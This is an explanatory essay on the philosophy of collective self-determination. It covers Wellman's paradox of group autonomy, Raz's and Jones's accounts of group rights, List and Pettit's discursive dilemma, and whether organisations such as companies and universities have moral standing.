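# Collective self-determination and whether it can matter for its own sake to a group's members

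## The question and the terms it needs

Collective self-determination means that a group decides its own common affairs without outsiders deciding for it. A country that makes its own laws has it, and so does a club whose members choose their own rules. Some philosophers call it group autonomy. It comes up in arguments about colonial rule, secession, indigenous government and how far a state may interfere in a church or an association, and it has been in the United Nations Charter since 1945.

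Part of its value is easy to explain. People who have to live with a decision tend to know their own circumstances better than outsiders do, and they have more reason to get it right. But many people think self-rule matters even where that advantage is missing, and it is hard to see why. Three claims, each of them plausible, produce the difficulty:

1. Only individuals matter in the end.
2. A group's self-rule can deserve respect even when it produces no better results than rule by outsiders.
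3. No individual member controls what the group decides.

The claim that only individuals matter rests on the observation that only a nation's members, and not the nation itself, can feel anything. In support of the claim about results, Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, imagine a competent and benevolent dictator who prevents famine, keeps the peace and respects everyone's rights. They think such a society would still lack something. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, uses a similar example from history. Late colonial governments often professed to rule for the good of the native population. Stilz imagines one that really did so and that protected basic rights as well as a local government would have. Stilz expects most people to agree that its subjects still had an objection to it, but grants that a committed opponent may deny this. As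 for control, changing any one person's vote would almost never change the result of a large election.

Together the claims leave nobody to whom self-rule could matter. If self-rule deserves respect apart from its results, somebody must have a stake in it. If only individuals matter, that must be the members and not the group. The usual reason for letting a person decide something is that it puts her in charge of her own life. Yet a member with one vote among thousands is in charge of very little, and a member on the losing side has to live with an outcome she voted against. Wellman (2003) named the problem in *The Paradox of Group Autonomy*. Some theorists avoid it by holding that groups matter in their own right, and others by denying that self-rule matters apart from its results. Lovett and Zuehl keep all three claims and argue that members can jointly author what they do together even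 though none of them controls it.

### Individualism and collectivism about value

Value individualism is the view that only individual persons (or other individual sentient beings) have ultimate moral value. A value individualist can still think orchestras, languages and parliaments are enormously important, as long as their importance ultimately comes from what they contribute to individual lives. Value collectivism is the view that some groups have ultimate moral value that doesn't derive from their members. The legal theorist Miodrag Jovanović holds this view of national, ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, but not of companies or trade unions, according to the political philosopher Peter Jones's entry *Group Rights* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

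Suppose that every speaker of a small language freely switches to a more widely spoken one, and that no individual, now or later, is worse off for it. A collectivist can still count the end of that linguistic community as a loss, but an individualist cannot, because no individual is worse off.

Individualists disagree about what follows from their view. Jones contrasts Michael Hartney, who takes it to rule out moral rights for groups altogether, with Christian List and Philip Pettit, who take it only to limit those rights to ones that benefit individuals. Seymour (2025), in *Individual and Collective Rights*, objects that moral individualism works like a religious principle in the arguments of Jones and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, and prefers John Rawls's treatment of whole peoples as the basic parties in international justice. The objection has some force, because writers on group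 rights more often assume individualism than argue for it. But they can support it by pointing out that groups lack sentience, and a collectivist needs to explain how things can go well or badly for a being that feels nothing.

### Kinds of value

Philosophers use "intrinsic value" in more than one way. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, Korsgaard (1996) complained that they had treated two contrasts as one. The first is between ends, which we value for their own sake, and means, which we value for the sake of something else. The second is between things whose value comes from themselves and things whose value comes from some other source.

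Money has instrumental value, meaning that it is good because of what it brings about. The pleasure of a hot bath is plausibly valuable because of its internal properties, since it is good because of how it feels, whatever else is going on in the world. A thing can also be valuable for its own sake without owing that value to its internal properties. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, give the example of Princess Diana's dress, which an admirer may value for its own sake, with no use for it in mind, because Diana owned it.

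Constitutive value is the value a thing has by being all or part of something good. An evening's talk with a friend may strengthen the friendship later, but it is also part of the friendship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* likewise distinguishes instrumental goods, which lead causally to something of intrinsic value, from constitutive goods, which amount to it. The entry treats the difference as unimportant for many purposes and counts both as "instrumental" in a broad sense.

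Lovett and Zuehl define intrinsic value as value that does not reduce to causal effects, and they add that a thing can have it by partly constituting something else of intrinsic value. On their usage, if governing ourselves together is part of living autonomously, and living autonomously is good in itself, then self-government has intrinsic value. On the encyclopedia's broad usage, its value would be instrumental in the same case, so two people could agree on all the facts and disagree only about which word to use.

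Lovett and Zuehl's definition is the more useful one for self-determination. The dispute is about whether any of self-rule's value remains after we subtract its effects, and a place in a good life would remain. Self-rule is also a relation to outsiders, because a group has it only as long as outsiders are not deciding for it. If "intrinsic" meant "owing to internal properties alone", self-determination could hardly have intrinsic value, and we would have settled the question by our choice of vocabulary.

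Intrinsic value in this sense can still depend on conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* recounts Korsgaard's example of a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. People may value luxurious instruments like this for their own sake, but only on condition that they are useful. Self-government might be similar. Lovett and Zuehl are open to the thought that it loses its value, or even becomes regrettable, when people use it to make sufficiently bad decisions. Someone who thinks so can still value self-government for its own sake, and not just for its results.

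### Valuing self-rule without valuing the group

Even if a group's self-determination has intrinsic value, it does not follow that the group itself has intrinsic value, or that value individualism is false. Friendship is similar. It is good for the two friends, and many people think it is good in itself, beyond the favours friends do for each other. Yet hardly anyone concludes that the pair is a third being whose interests we must weigh alongside theirs.

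The tempting inference overlooks the distinction between what is good and for whose sake it is good. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a post on the blog *Philosophy, et cetera*, adds this distinction to Korsgaard's two. Whether a thing has value for its own sake is a separate question from whether it is of "ultimate concern", meaning that we have reason to act on its behalf. Self-rule could be valuable apart from its effects even if we have reason to protect it only for the members' sake.

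Nobody can have collective self-determination alone, but that does not prevent it from being good for individual members. The legal theorist Denise Réaume calls such goods participatory because a person can enjoy them only if others enjoy them too, as with a team game or a convivial party. She concludes that only groups can have rights to them. Jones replies that the interests at stake can still be those of the individuals who share the good. A party, for example, is good for each of its guests, not for a separate entity made up of them.

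This means self-rule could matter for its own sake even if only individuals matter ultimately, but it does not show that self-rule does matter in this way. Someone who thinks it does must still explain what a member gains from her group's self-rule, apart from its results, when she does not control the outcome. The gain is much less obvious in a state of fifty million people than in a friendship, where everyone can name it.

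### Acting, having standing, and mattering to members

Discussions of group autonomy often move between three questions without distinguishing them: whether a group can act, whether it has moral standing (so that its interests count for their own sake), and whether its self-rule matters to its members. An answer to one rarely settles another.

The philosopher Peter French inferred that companies are full moral persons from their capacity to act. An oil company with offices, rules and a board, for example, can buy land or join a cartel. Jones notes that a robot could also be an agent, but that agency alone would not give it rights. Conversely, Keith Graham, another philosopher, argues that a group may flourish or suffer injustice without being a moral agent.

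We can't infer what self-rule means to a group's members from the group's ability to act or its standing. A pension fund with shares in a thousand companies may not care whether any of them runs its own affairs, as long as they pay dividends. Speakers of a minority language may care intensely about getting a body to make decisions on their behalf, even if they have never had one. An account of how committees form judgements, or a proof that nations have interests, would not solve the puzzle about members without also explaining what they get out of self-rule.

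### "Its" right or "their" right

Much of the argument about self-determination concerns rights. A group right belongs to a group as a group, not to each member separately. A citizen's right to vote is an individual right, even though she has it only because she belongs to the state. A people's right to govern itself is a group right, if it is a right at all, because nobody can exercise it alone.

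Jones distinguishes two conceptions of who holds such a right. On the corporate conception, the group holds it as a single entity with its own moral standing. On the collective conception, the members hold it jointly because of interests they share, and the group has no moral standing separate from theirs. Value collectivism fits naturally with the corporate conception. Individualists who want group rights tend to favour the collective one, but not always. Dwight Newman, a Canadian legal scholar, attributes irreducible interests and standing to groups while insisting that the well-being of individual persons is what ultimately matters.

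The best-known version of the collective conception comes from Raz, who holds that a person has a right when some aspect of her well-being is reason enough to put others under a duty. Raz sets three conditions for a collective right, which Jones quotes:

- The interests of human beings justify putting somebody under a duty.
- People have these interests because they belong to a group, and what they have an interest in is a public good. They are entitled to it because it benefits them as members. (A public good is one that is open to every member and that one member's enjoyment does not use up.)
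- No single member's interest in the good would be enough to justify the duty.

Jones illustrates the idea with a city whose traffic endangers pedestrians. One pedestrian's interest in a network of safe walkways could not be enough to give the authorities a duty to build it, but the interests of all the pedestrians together might be. They would then have a right to it together that none of them has alone. Similarly, the interests of all a colony's residents in self-government may be enough to give an empire a duty to leave, even if one resident's interest is not.

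There is also a moral reason for treating the right as shared among the members. Jones imagines a nation in which only one person has a right that the nation be self-determining. The other nationals would belong to a self-governing unit because he alone was entitled to it, and he would have a right over their lives that they lacked.

The collective conception has its own difficulties. If the members are the right-holders, the right-holder changes every time somebody joins or dies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a nation keeps the same claim over centuries. Jones thinks this does little harm so long as the members' interests stay reasonably continuous. A harder case is a football club that would do better without one of its players. Dropping him serves his interest as a member only because it serves the club's, so the group's interest seems to come first. And because Raz lets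 numbers affect whether a right exists and how weighty it is, some critics fear that large groups will outweigh the individuals whom rights are supposed to protect. Preda (2013) argues more fundamentally, in *Group rights and shared interests*, that interests can justify a group right only if we posit an irreducible collective interest, which brings back the corporate conception.

Even if Raz's account survives all this, it does not solve the puzzle about self-rule. It explains how the interests of many members can add up to a right that none of them has alone, but it assumes that each member has some interest in the group's governing itself. If members had an interest only in good government, their interests would add up to a right to good government, which a well-run empire could satisfy.

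### The wording in international law

Article 1(2) of the UN Charter refers to "respect for the principle of equal rights and self-determination of peoples." In 1966 the UN adopted two human rights covenants, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. Both open with an article that reads "all peoples have the right of self-determination." Under that right, peoples "freely determine their political status" and freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development (quoted in Stilz). The article also gives peoples the right to dispose of their natural wealth and resources and not to lose their means of subsistence.

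The holder of the right is therefore a people, and the wording fits either the corporate or the collective conception. The context favours the collective one, because the preambles describe the covenant rights as human rights. As Jones observes, human beings can hold a human right jointly, but a right that belongs to a corporate entity is not plausibly a human right. Many commentators reject the idea of group human rights altogether and insist that human rights belong only to individuals.

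Legal texts can create a legal right without showing that there is a moral reason for it. The texts on self-determination also leave legal questions unsettled. Lawyers agree that the principle covered the overseas colonies, but Stilz lists questions they still dispute, including who counts as the "self", whether a people can be self-determining under an undemocratic government, and whether minorities inside an existing state also have the right.

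## A tennis club's decision and the paradox of group autonomy

International law reserves self-determination for peoples, but much smaller groups claim something similar. Wellman illustrates group autonomy with a tennis club whose members vote to serve alcohol in their clubhouse. If the neighbours tell the club to drop the plan, the members can answer that outsiders should respect the decision because the club made it. They can say this without claiming that the bar is a good idea.

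The claim covers only the club's own affairs, so the neighbours can still complain if drunk members drive home through the village. Outsiders can also criticise a decision loudly and still respect it, as long as they do not overrule it.

The claim is hard to explain to two people. Ruth is a member who voted against the bar. Martin is not a member, but he has run bars for twenty years and can see that this one will lose money and drive families away. If the vote deserves respect, Martin may not block the bar, even though he would choose better for the club than its members did. It is also not obvious that Ruth gains whatever other members gain when outsiders respect their vote, because the club did the opposite of what she wanted.

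### Why individuals should decide for themselves

Wellman begins with individuals. Most people think that adults should be free to make their own choices when these harm nobody else. One justification is that people usually fare best when they have authority over their own affairs. As Wellman puts it, each person is likely to know the most about her own welfare, care the most about it and be in the best position to promote it.

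This justification doesn't apply when someone else actually knows better. Suppose a woman leaves a secure job to open a bookshop, and her brother, an accountant, correctly predicts that it will fail. He may try to talk her out of it, but most people think he would wrong her by secretly cancelling the lease, even if that left her richer.

The brother has what philosophers call a deontological reason to keep out of it. Wellman later developed the idea with the philosopher Andrew Altman. In *A Liberal Theory of International Justice*, Altman and Wellman (2009) say that acting against such a reason would wrong somebody, and that it requires us to set aside other considerations that would normally count. Their example is a couple, Jane and Jack, who are raising two young children. The neighbours know much more about education and would make better decisions about the children's schooling. But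 Jane and Jack are not negligent, so the neighbours should conclude that interfering would wrong them, and that nothing else matters here. The example shows two people jointly holding authority that an outsider's better judgement does not cancel, though it is an imperfect model for a tennis club because parents decide for their children as well as for themselves.

In a review of Wellman's *A Theory of Secession*, Morris explains that Wellman thinks we have deontological reasons to respect groups too. On this view, the group as a whole exercises group autonomy, and our duty to respect it can bind us even if interference would be better for the members, or for everyone. An explanation of group autonomy therefore has to show why Martin should keep out even when he is right about the bar. An individualist explanation also has to trace his duty back to people like Ruth.

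### Members' well-being

Wellman considers three explanations. One extends the argument about welfare from individuals to groups. Clubs that run themselves will generally serve their members better, for the same reasons. So although Ruth lost the vote on the bar, over the years she may well do better in a club run by its members than in one run by strangers.

It gives Martin no reason to keep out, though, because he does know better. A defender could answer that people who interfere usually only think they know better, so we should have a firm rule against interference and apply it to everyone. That is good policy, but it doesn't explain why Martin would be wronging the members. It shows at most that he would be breaking a useful rule, like someone who drives through a red light on an empty road.

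### Members' autonomy and freedom of association

Perhaps group autonomy is just the autonomy of the members, which they happen to exercise together. That would explain Martin's case, because by blocking the bar he would be interfering with other people's choices, much as the accountant would if he cancelled his sister's lease.

The difficulty is that Ruth did not choose the bar, and no single member who voted for it controlled the result. Lovett and Zuehl list Altman and Wellman among the philosophers who raise this objection to treating a citizen's say in politics as the same thing as her control over her private life.

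In a tennis club, freedom of association offers a way round the problem. Ruth joined voluntarily, accepted rules that let the members settle such matters by vote, and can resign. Outsiders who respect the vote are respecting an arrangement she chose, even though she did not choose this outcome. Martin has no part in the arrangement, so he has no more authority over the clubhouse than over a stranger's dinner party.

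Freedom of association explains most of what outsiders owe the club without requiring an unusual kind of group right. But it explains less if Ruth had little choice about joining, for example because her parents enrolled her as a child or because the club has the only courts for fifty miles. It also protects a club however its members choose to run it. If they had all joined a commercial club whose owner makes every rule, they would have chosen that arrangement just as freely, and Martin would have no more right to interfere. So freedom of association explains why outsiders should leave a club alone, but not why members might care about deciding things themselves instead of leaving them to an owner.

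The explanation is much weaker for states. Wellman, in *A Theory of Secession* (2005), compares political membership with marriage and religion. If parents chose their children's spouses and the law allowed divorce only from an abusive spouse, nobody would say the children had freedom of association. They would need to be free to refuse the marriage, or to leave it for their own reasons. By the same standard, citizens would need to be free to leave their state whenever they liked, taking their land with them, even if they then lived under no government.

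A state could not survive unlimited freedom of association. To keep the peace, it has to govern everyone in a continuous territory, and if it governed only those who had agreed to it, there would be gaps throughout its territory. Wellman thinks we must choose between the two, and he chooses workable states.

Some philosophers try to avoid the choice by arguing that citizens have already consented, perhaps by voting. Wellman replies that elections never offer voters the option of having no government. He compares the voter with a kidnap victim who tells her captor she would rather be shot than stabbed. She has expressed a preference, but she has not agreed to die. A citizen who loses an election never had the option of staying out, whereas Ruth could have stayed out of the club, which is why losing a vote there does not violate her autonomy.

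She can emigrate, but then she has to leave her home, find a country that will take her, and live under that country's government. Altman and Wellman themselves hold that a legitimate state may turn away everyone who applies to enter. If all states did so, nobody could leave the one they were born in. People born into a church or a nation face a milder version of the problem. They did not join, and they may lose their family and friends if they leave.

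Wellman, as Morris summarises him, uses an example to explain why a state may coerce people who never agreed to it. A driver called Antonio picks up a hitchhiker called Bathsheba and agrees to take her to the next town and no farther. When they arrive, gangs are destroying the town, and she begs him to drive on. Antonio has a duty to do so, despite their agreement, because she is in great danger and helping her requires little sacrifice. Wellman thinks that citizens, similarly, may not opt out of the state if that would leave others in lawlessness. Morris thinks this argument might justify the coercion needed to prevent certain harms, but he finds it hard to see how it would justify making people pay for universities or health care.

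However widely the argument applies, it creates a problem for the appeal to members' autonomy. If a state can be legitimate without its citizens' consent, outsiders who leave it alone cannot simply be respecting a choice each citizen made.

The legal theorist Fernando Tesón accepts that consequence and uses it to argue against group autonomy. In *Self-Determination*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he argues that groups have no minds of their own and have moral value only as long as they are voluntary. An individual who follows a foolish plan is at least following her own, but a ruler with a plan for society forces other people into it, and a majority often does the same. On Tesón's view, the vote on the bar is unobjectionable because Ruth can resign, but a vote for national independence is morally suspect if it takes unwilling people along.

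This view takes the outvoted member more seriously than any rival view does. But it implies that rule by outsiders is no worse in kind than rule by one's own majority. A foreign governor and a home parliament both force dissenters into projects they did not choose, and if force is the only objection, it should not matter to the dissenters which one does it. Anyone who thinks colonial rule is objectionable even when it is no more coercive than local rule needs a different explanation.

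### Value collectivism

The remaining explanation is that the group matters in its own right. Martin would then wrong the club itself by blocking the bar, even though Ruth gets nothing out of the vote, because he would owe his duty to the club rather than to her.

Wellman can't accept this solution because he wants to keep value individualism. It also fits the tennis club badly. If all the members lost interest in tennis and closed the club, some of them might be sad, but nobody would think they had a duty to keep it going for the club's own sake. Even Jovanović does not extend his collectivism about nations to companies or trade unions. A collectivist of this kind might explain why we should respect a nation's decisions, but would need another theory for the club's.

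A further problem, which also affects nations, is that a thing can be valuable without having any authority over what happens to it. Cathedrals, for example, are valuable and we look after them, but they don't make decisions that we have to respect. If the club's flourishing matters for its own sake, and Martin would make it flourish more, then the collectivist has a reason to let him in. To justify keeping him out, she has to say that the club's own decisions matter even when they are bad for the club, which is what she set out to explain.

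### The paradox

Wellman finds none of the three explanations fully adequate. The appeal to well-being fails when outsiders would choose better, and the appeal to members' autonomy fails when members are outvoted in groups they never chose to join. Value collectivism requires rejecting the idea that only individuals ultimately matter.

Wellman argues against the view that we have reason to respect group decisions only when doing so has good results, which would leave nothing to explain. According to Morris, he argues that on this view we could not explain why outsiders should respect a just state's sovereignty, or why colonising people would be wrong even if it improved their lives. Most importantly, we could not fully explain the case for democracy, since most people believe they have a right to it even if another system would produce better results. The paradox is that we seem to have reasons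 to respect group autonomy that we can neither explain nor give up.

Morris is less troubled than Wellman by giving them up. He thinks that democracy's results already make a strong case for it, and he would not always prefer it to a less democratic republic that promised better results. He points out that democracies already contain institutions that are not obviously democratic, such as the Federal Reserve and the higher courts in the United States. But this is weak evidence against Wellman. An unelected central bank that a legislature set up and can reform is more like a manager whom a tennis club hires to run its bar, and can later dismiss, than like Martin taking the bar over. Morris's willingness to trade democracy for better results is the more serious challenge, because Wellman's argument works only on people who would refuse the trade.

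### A right that only the group can hold

Altman and Wellman try to resolve the paradox with a right that belongs to the group and does not reduce to the rights of its members. In their view, a state is legitimate if it adequately protects the human rights of its own people and respects the rights of everyone else. They argue that any legitimate state has a moral right to run its own affairs, whether or not its people share a culture or ancestry, and that this right holds even if breaking up all the world's states and sharing out their powers would bring important advantages.

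They call this right "irreducibly collective" because the members can exercise it only jointly and because it cannot be derived from each citizen's right to run her own life. Deriving it that way would require citizens to have consented to the state, and no modern state has obtained meaningful consent from most of its citizens.

One critic has called a state's right to self-determination a "Hegelian myth" that turns the state into a kind of super-person whose interests can override those of its citizens. Altman and Wellman reply that a state is a politically organised population, not a person, and that it has this right only if it protects individual rights. They add that although the state holds the right, a foreign power that overrules a legitimate state wrongs the citizens rather than the state, because only the citizens' lives ultimately matter.

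Altman and Wellman think foreign rule wrongs people by failing to respect them, rather than by violating each citizen's personal autonomy. People can deserve respect for what they have achieved as well as for being free and equal persons, and running a state that protects everyone's rights is an achievement that its citizens share. A foreign power that takes over treats this achievement as if it had no value. The people of a colony may not have had the chance to achieve it yet, but they can still deserve respect for being able to. Wellman compares colonial rule with a law that forbids women to drive, which insults every woman who could drive safely.

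On this theory, a foreign government that could run a legitimate state's schools more effectively should still keep out, just as Jane and Jack's neighbours should. The theory gives less protection to outvoted members. Since the right belongs to the group, Altman and Wellman conclude that a people may use it to choose an undemocratic government, provided that government still protects human rights. A citizen who would rather keep her vote has no automatic complaint, because her claim that outsiders should respect her group's decisions does not entitle her to take part in making them. After a generation, there might be nobody alive who has had any say in how the country is run, and it is then unclear in what sense the group, rather than its rulers, is still determining anything.

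Their argument about immigration has a similar result. They compare a state that excludes foreigners to a person who chooses to stay single, and say that both are using their freedom of association. But when the group uses its freedom to exclude a foreigner, a citizen who would gladly live or work alongside that foreigner loses some of her own freedom of association. This makes sense only if the group's freedom is something other than the sum of its members' freedoms, and if it is, we can fairly ask what it does for them.

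### What a citizen gets from the group's will

Lovett and Zuehl turn this question into a general objection to "corporatist" views of self-government, and they count Altman and Wellman among those who hold one. On these views, the citizens together form a group agent with a will of its own, and the group is autonomous when the state acts on that will. Lovett and Zuehl ask why this should matter to any individual citizen. They find it mysterious how it could serve the obvious candidate, her interest in her own autonomy, since the group's will is by definition distinct from hers. They think the objection works equally well if we restate the view in terms of rights. Their own solution relies on intentions that the members share instead of a separate group will.

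The tennis club illustrates the objection. Suppose the club, as distinct from its members, wants a bar. If it gets one, Ruth doesn't benefit. Even the members who voted for the bar are pleased because they wanted it themselves, and learning that the club had wanted it too would add little.

A defender of Altman and Wellman can reply that they never gave the state a will of this kind, since they deny that it is a person. That is fair, but if there are only citizens, some of whom won the vote and some of whom lost, Altman and Wellman still have to explain what makes the result a decision of the whole population and not just of the winners.

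Their better reply to Lovett and Zuehl is that the connection lies in the citizen's stake in being treated with respect, which she can have without controlling anything. If twenty volunteers run a village library well, and the council takes it over because its own staff would run it slightly better, each volunteer may reasonably feel slighted, including one who lost every vote at their meetings.

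But the appeal to respect is not enough on its own. Refusing to lend a good driver my car does not insult her, though denying that she can drive may. Keeping people from using an ability disrespects them only if they had some claim to use it. The volunteers' complaint is strong if the library was theirs to run, and much weaker if the council had only asked them to look after it for the summer. So the appeal to respect seems to presuppose the right to self-determination that it was meant to support. Martin could even interfere without denying the members' competence, by sincerely telling them that they run their club well but that he would run it a little better.

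It is also unclear who deserves the respect. Small children and people who arrived last month have contributed little to the achievement of running a state, and a career criminal may have worked against it. Yet if a neighbouring power annexed the country, it would seem to wrong them too. If annexation wronged only the citizens who contributed, self-determination would be a reward for good citizenship, and a new arrival would have no complaint of her own.

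The defender could still deny that every wrong damages an interest. If a guest secretly reads my diary and never mentions it, he wrongs me even though my life goes on as before. Perhaps foreign powers can wrong citizens in the same way, without depriving them of any benefit. This would give outsiders a duty to keep out, but it would not give members a reason to value self-rule when nobody is threatening it, and Lovett and Zuehl were asking what is good about governing ourselves. To answer them, a defender of the collective right would have to show how a group can have a will that is distinct from each member's and still belongs to the members in some way that matters.

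## A committee that decides as one body, and whether that gives it moral standing

A group can reach a decision that most or even all of its members reject. This can happen without a group mind if the group has a way of voting and a reason to keep its decisions consistent with one another.

Suppose the tennis club asks a committee of three, Anna, Ben and Ruth, to decide whether to open the bar. The club's rules allow a bar only if the club can afford it (P) and the noise will not disturb the neighbours (Q). So the committee should open the bar if it accepts "P and Q", and otherwise not. The three members reach the following views.

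| | P: the club can afford it | Q: it will not disturb the neighbours | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Ruth | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent. Ben and Ruth each doubt one of the conditions, so they both reject the conjunction. But if the committee adopts the majority view in every column, it holds that the club can afford a bar, that the bar will not disturb the neighbours, and that the two are not both true. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed the same pattern in courts with several judges.

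A committee that has to explain its decision to the club needs a consistent set of answers. It could vote on P and on Q and let the conclusion follow, but then it opens the bar although two of its three members think it should not. Or it could vote only on the conclusion and turn the bar down, but then it has to tell the club which condition the bar failed, and whichever one it names, a majority thinks the bar met it. Any consistent set of answers will include at least one that most members disagree with.

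### Why a better voting rule does not help

List and Pettit prove that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. No procedure for turning members' judgements into group judgements can do all of the following:

- It works for every combination of views that members might hold, as long as each member's own views are complete and logically coherent.
- It treats members alike, so that it makes no difference which member holds which views.
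- It treats propositions alike, so that the group's answer on each one depends only on who accepts it, and in the same way for all of them.
- It always gives the group an answer to every question, without contradictions, and the group accepts whatever follows from its other answers.

The example of the bar committee shows why. P, Q and the denial of "P and Q" each have two supporters, so a procedure that treats both members and propositions alike must accept all three or reject all three. If the committee accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it must accept "P and Q", because it has to give some answer, even though it has rejected P.

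Real groups cope by giving up one of these demands. Some let the chair decide, and others vote on the conditions and derive the conclusion. Discussion helps if it shifts the members' views so that they could stand in a single line with the supporters of each claim at one end and its opponents at the other. With an odd number of members, majority voting then produces the views of the person in the middle. A group can also require larger majorities. When there are three propositions to settle, a threshold of more than two-thirds rules out contradictions, but a committee of three would then need unanimity, and the bar committee would reach no view on any of the propositions.

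### From consistent judgements to a group agent

Inconsistent decisions are more likely to cause problems for a group that pursues its purposes over several years than for a committee that meets once, because the group's old decisions limit its new ones. List and Pettit describe a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence, each time after a majority vote. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If a majority votes against those cuts, and the party cannot borrow the difference, it has promised three things that it cannot deliver together.

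In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that any group that avows purposes will face the dilemma and must impose consistency on itself as a group, instead of leaving it to each member. He regards groups that do this as subjects with intentions of their own, and even as institutional persons.

The bar committee is not the best evidence for this. If it votes on the two conditions and draws the conclusion, its final position is the same as Anna's, and a sceptic could say that the procedure just let her decide. In another of List and Pettit's examples, the group reaches a position that no member holds. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. Each thinks that two of these conditions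 hold, but each doubts a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet a majority accepts each condition, so if the company reasons from those votes, it gives up the pay rise.

The company's judgement still depends entirely on what the employees think and the rules they use. List and Pettit deny only that we can work out a group's view on a question from its members' views on that question.

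List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues more generally that if social scientists cannot explain what certain groups do without treating them as agents, we have good though not conclusive grounds for believing that they are agents, just as we believe in physical forces because physicists need them in their explanations. He defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both. Economists treat firms this way, and scholars of international relations treat states this way.

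The definition is undemanding, and List accepts that we can interpret even a thermostat as meeting it. This makes it plausible that a company is an agent, but hard to believe that anything morally important follows from agency alone.

### Commitments and responsibility

Unlike a thermostat, a company can sign a contract, realise that it is about to break it, and change course. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, List and Pettit's later book *Group Agency* (2011) counts as a person any agent that can operate within a system of obligations, and many organisations can. Consistency helps make this possible, because nobody could rely on a promise from a committee whose answer changed whenever somebody reworded the motion.

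Group agents may also be able to bear responsibility. List sets three conditions: an agent must be able to judge right and wrong and act on its judgement, have access to the relevant information, and control its choices. A company with suitable procedures can meet these conditions, but a crowd of pedestrians cannot, even if its movements cause a fatal crush.

In 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List argues that we can't infer that the company was responsible just because otherwise nobody was, since it may just be an unfortunate fact that nobody is fully responsible for some harms.

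List argues that a group can meet the three conditions, and that we cannot always divide its responsibility among its members. He describes a court whose judges vote in the same pattern as the employees. The court finds a defendant liable for breach of contract by taking a majority vote on each of three requirements for liability, although every judge privately thinks the defendant is not liable. If judges were responsible only for verdicts they had supported, none of them would be responsible for this one. Individuals can still be to blame for what they did as managers, directors or founders, but List sees no reason to expect their shares of responsibility to add up to the group's.

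If List is right, other people can have complaints against a company. It doesn't follow that the company can have complaints of its own, which it would need to have moral standing. We already separate responsibility and moral standing in the case of babies, whom we can wrong although they are not responsible for anything.

### Persons without moral standing

List and Pettit think that group agents lack the moral importance of human beings. Because they are value individualists, they limit groups to rights that benefit individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they would also give groups fewer rights than people, because organisations are often much more powerful than the individuals they deal with, but they see no reason to reduce groups' responsibilities.

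List defends this position by distinguishing two grounds for rights. A doctor has certain professional rights because the arrangement serves society, and a university's right to own buildings is similar. But a person has some rights simply because she matters. List thinks that nothing can matter in this way unless it has at least the potential for conscious experience. He argues that consciousness seems to require dense internal feedback like that of the human cortex, which no existing organisation has. A population might acquire such feedback if every person imitated one neuron, as in a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block.

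His other reason is that the alternatives give worse results. If agency were enough for moral standing, we would have to extend moral concern to British Petroleum and self-driving cars. If standing required the ability to make moral judgements, corporations could qualify but great apes would not.

Some philosophers reply that groups can feel things through their members. A soldier may feel shame on behalf of her regiment over something that would not trouble her as a private person. But the shame is still her experience, so an individualist can count it as bad for her without counting the regiment as another victim.

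### Promises to Oxford and a vote for Goldman Sachs

Our ordinary attitudes do not fit this picture neatly. Lovett and Riedener point out in *Group agents and moral status* that we seem to owe things to organisations. Someone who promises the University of Oxford to set up a degree programme and then does nothing seems to wrong the university. A man who had a happy childhood in an orphanage seems to owe it help when it runs short of money, even if everyone who looked after him has left. Sending flowers to the former staff would be kind, but it would not meet that obligation. But Goldman Sachs has no claim to a vote, and Standard Oil had no right to life that could protect it from being broken up.

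The idea that organisations have standing because they are agents does not easily explain this pattern. If agency gave Oxford a claim to have promises to it kept, it should also have given Standard Oil a claim to survive, because breaking up a company damages its agency at least as much as breaking a promise to it does.

Lovett and Riedener conclude that organisations only appear to have moral standing. When we seem to owe an organisation something, we owe it to the members, who have an interest in taking part in successful group agency. People want to do difficult things well together, and a large organisation can do things that no individual could, such as caring for thousands of orphans over a century. Breaking a promise to Oxford spoils something its members are doing together. Some bankers might like Goldman Sachs to have a vote, but everybody else's interest in keeping companies out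 of elections outweighs theirs.

This nearly answers the puzzle about self-rule. It gives individual members a stake in what their group does, and Ruth has one even when she loses a vote, because voting on a committee is a way of taking part in its agency. But the members' interest is in successful agency, which is not the same as self-rule. If Martin, the outsider who knows about bars, stopped the club from making one expensive mistake, the members might achieve more together. Lovett and Riedener also think that taking part is good for people only if they endorse it, so a cook whose owner forces him to work in a restaurant gains nothing from its success. They conclude that their view undermines the obligations of people living under autocracies, but not those of citizens in democracies.

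### Mattering less than a person

In 2001 Keith Graham argued that collectives can matter morally without having the importance of human beings. If so, companies could have some moral standing even though it would be absurd to give Goldman Sachs a vote. That absurdity is a problem only for someone who thinks a group must have either the full standing of a person or none.

Graham does not make a group's moral standing depend on whether it is an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him as rejecting the argument that groups cannot have rights because they feel nothing. His view suits people who regret the loss of a language that its speakers freely gave up, because they can say that the loss is real but too small to oblige anyone to keep speaking it.

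Lovett and Riedener's challenge still applies to a weaker kind of standing. If Goldman Sachs matters a little because it is an agent, it seems to have a weak claim to a vote, which stronger considerations outweigh, but most people would say it has no claim at all. Graham can avoid this problem by basing standing on something other than agency, but he then needs to explain why that basis supports some claims and not others.

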